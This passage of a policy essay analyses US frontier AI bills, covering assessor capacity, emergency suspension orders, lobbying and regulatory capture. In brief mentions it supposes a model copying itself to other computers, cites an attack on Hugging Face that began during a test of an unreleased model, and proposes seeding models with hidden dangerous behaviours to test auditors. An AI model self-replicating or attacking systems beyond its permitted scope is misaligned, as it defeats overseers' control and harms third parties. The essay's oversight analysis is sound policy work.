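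Suppose six developers reach the act's top tier. Each needs a report at least every six months, so together they need at least twelve a year, plus more when a model changes significantly. If one team can do four thorough reports a year, those twelve would fully occupy three teams. With only one licensed assessor, every developer would have to accept its price and timetable, and the Under Secretary could hardly revoke its licence without stopping the whole system.

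Demand for outside auditors is growing. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires outside audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out, and those begin in 2028. Virginia has passed a law about assessors that does not require anyone to use them. The voluntary accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September also calls for external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

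More powerful models are also harder to oversee, according to Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, the institute that promotes such audits. She told AP that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". She has nevertheless praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes increasing the supply of auditors through an accreditation programme with several grades, so that a small group could qualify in one speciality, such as biological tests, without covering everything. Groups could then combine for a full audit. The FRONTIER Act allows this, since an assessor may delegate parts of the work to specialists if it stays responsible for the result. The paper also proposes a non-profit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that has supervised American accounting firms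 since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says private assessors lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In November, he and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine each covered model before release. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but it could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

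Gottheimer is probably right about weapons, because a useful test of whether a model can help to build one may depend on classified information. Security clearances matter much less for judging whether a company tests its models honestly or guards its weights. An agency could therefore run the weapons tests, and private assessors could check the company's other testing and its security.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

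Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would need no permission to begin work on a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend that work if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover training, internal use and release, and it would apply to every frontier developer, including the smallest. A hostile official could misuse it more easily than any other part of the bill, and the drafters put time limits on it.

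The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case and would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time.

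Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March 2029 and the developer asks for a hearing the next day. The Secretary must decide by 1 April. If the developer loses and a final order follows that day, the order lasts until 30 June unless the Secretary or a court ends it sooner. A start-up that spends $10 million a month would have spent about $40 million by then without being able to use the model.

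No court could review the order before 1 April, except to decide whether the law was constitutional. After that, the developer could go to the federal district court in Washington, which would have to hear the case quickly but could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The official who runs the hearing may be someone the Secretary has chosen. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who runs the rest of the system, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The safeguards against a Secretary who wants to help a friend's company therefore mostly apply after an order is issued. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary must publish final orders.

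Even so, a developer would be much better off than Anthropic was in June, because it would know the reason for the order, the conditions for lifting it and when it would lapse. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could give a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreigners, and use export controls again. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

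Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a judge could order a suspension, and the Commerce Department would have to request it from the federal district court in Washington, The News International reports. The article says the draft sets a high bar because the threat must be both imminent and catastrophic. The FRONTIER Act sets nearly the same bar, so the main difference is who decides and how fast. A judge can act within hours when the facts are simple, but a model that is copying itself to other computers may leave officials little time to explain the facts to anyone.

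The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins his party's House leadership in January, wants to pass it before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computation to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

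| Bill | Who could stop or delay a model | Main limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then 90 days at a time with a new finding for each renewal |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent threat of a catastrophe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Only after an incident outside structured testing |
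| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | 30 days to review, or 60 with an extension; if the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release |

Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside testing. An order under the FRONTIER Act could have covered that model, but only if officials had judged that it threatened a catastrophe, and the damage at Hugging Face was far smaller.

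Ordering a company to repair its safeguards is a step between recommending a repair and stopping its model. In July, Fathom asked for tools that would let officials press a company to fix its safeguards well before a catastrophe is imminent. Representative Trahan's outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, published on 19 November, would let officials order such fixes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). She had not released the bill's text by late November. Repair orders should be easier on newcomers than suspensions, because a company can usually keep operating while it makes the repairs.

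### What AI companies ask for

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Critics of licensing mostly fear a version in which leading companies support strict rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. People who study AI policy seem to worry more that industry influence will produce weak rules or none. That was the main concern among the 17 experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by steering officials towards some problems and away from others, and 13 described direct advocacy. These are the experts' opinions, and the study does not measure how much industry influence changed any law.

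OpenSecrets, which tracks political money in Washington, counted 648 companies that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million. These totals do not show what the companies asked for, and a company may spend as much to strengthen a bill as to defeat it.

The leading AI companies have taken mixed public positions on regulation, which do not fit a simple account of incumbents trying to keep out competitors. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which did not require a licence, arguing that Congress should make such rules. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 1047 would have been a poor way to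 burden smaller rivals, since it covered only models that cost at least $100 million in computation.

Large developers have come closer to supporting the laws they helped to shape. The journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI both helped to shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, and she expects a federal law based on those state laws to meet less resistance as a result. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named disclosure and outside audits as ideas that both large developers and safety advocates support.

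That agreement could mean that the rules are sensible, or that the companies have made them harmless. Illinois, whose law the two companies negotiated, also has the strictest audit requirement, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But the bill might have been stricter without them. A researcher could find out by comparing the drafts from before and after each round of negotiation to see whether the changes reduced costs for everyone, shifted them to smaller firms or removed a protection.

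A company's support for a rule is poor evidence of whether the rule improves safety. Suppose a rule costs a leading firm $10 million a year and keeps out a rival that would have taken $200 million of its profit. The firm gains $190 million, so it will support the rule whether or not the rival's model is dangerous. If the rival was about to release a model that could help amateurs make a pathogen, the public gains too. If the model was harmless, the public loses a cheaper product and gets nothing in return.

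A rule should treat newcomers the same as equally safe incumbents. A duty to keep dangerous tests off the internet meets this standard, even if every large company likes it, because any developer can comply and it prevents a known kind of accident. A duty to have ten years of experience, or to join a body run by the leading firms, would fail. Some rules that incumbents dislike also protect nobody. India's advisory annoyed large and small companies alike, and would have kept out careful developers as readily as careless ones.

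### Signs that a gate is working

The number of refusals is a poor measure of how well a regulator's review works. A regulator that never refuses anyone may be lax, or developers may have improved their models because they expected a strict review. Regulators should therefore record what each model could do when the developer first submitted it and what had changed by the time of approval. If reviewers regularly find serious flaws that developers then repair, the review is making models safer even if the regulator eventually approves every application.

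Officials could also test assessors by giving them models in which researchers have hidden dangerous behaviours, and counting how many each assessor finds. A small test proves little, because an assessor that finds ten flaws out of ten might still miss up to 26 per cent of such flaws in general. At that miss rate, it would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.74<sup>10</sup>) of a perfect score. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent, it would have to find 59 out of 59. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, so a good score is necessary but doesn't prove that an assessor would find real flaws.

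Waiting times by company size are the most useful figures for judging whether new companies can enter the market. The slowest cases matter as much as the average, because a single year-long delay can ruin a start-up. If small applicants wait twice as long as large ones with similar models, the authority should have to explain why. It should also publish who lobbied it about an application and every job its senior staff take with a developer or an assessor.

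The FRONTIER Act would produce some of this evidence. Congress's auditors would report every year on how many assessors hold licences, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are of the AI industry and what keeps others out of the market. The Secretary would report twice a year on every emergency order and the result of every appeal. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President annual combined figures on serious incidents, with company names removed.

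These reports would reveal little about developers that changed their plans or closed because of the law. To count the companies that never entered, researchers would need to estimate how many would have entered without the law, as Adams and Gramlich did for banks. Their estimate drew on more than thirty years of bank openings, and frontier AI has no comparable record.
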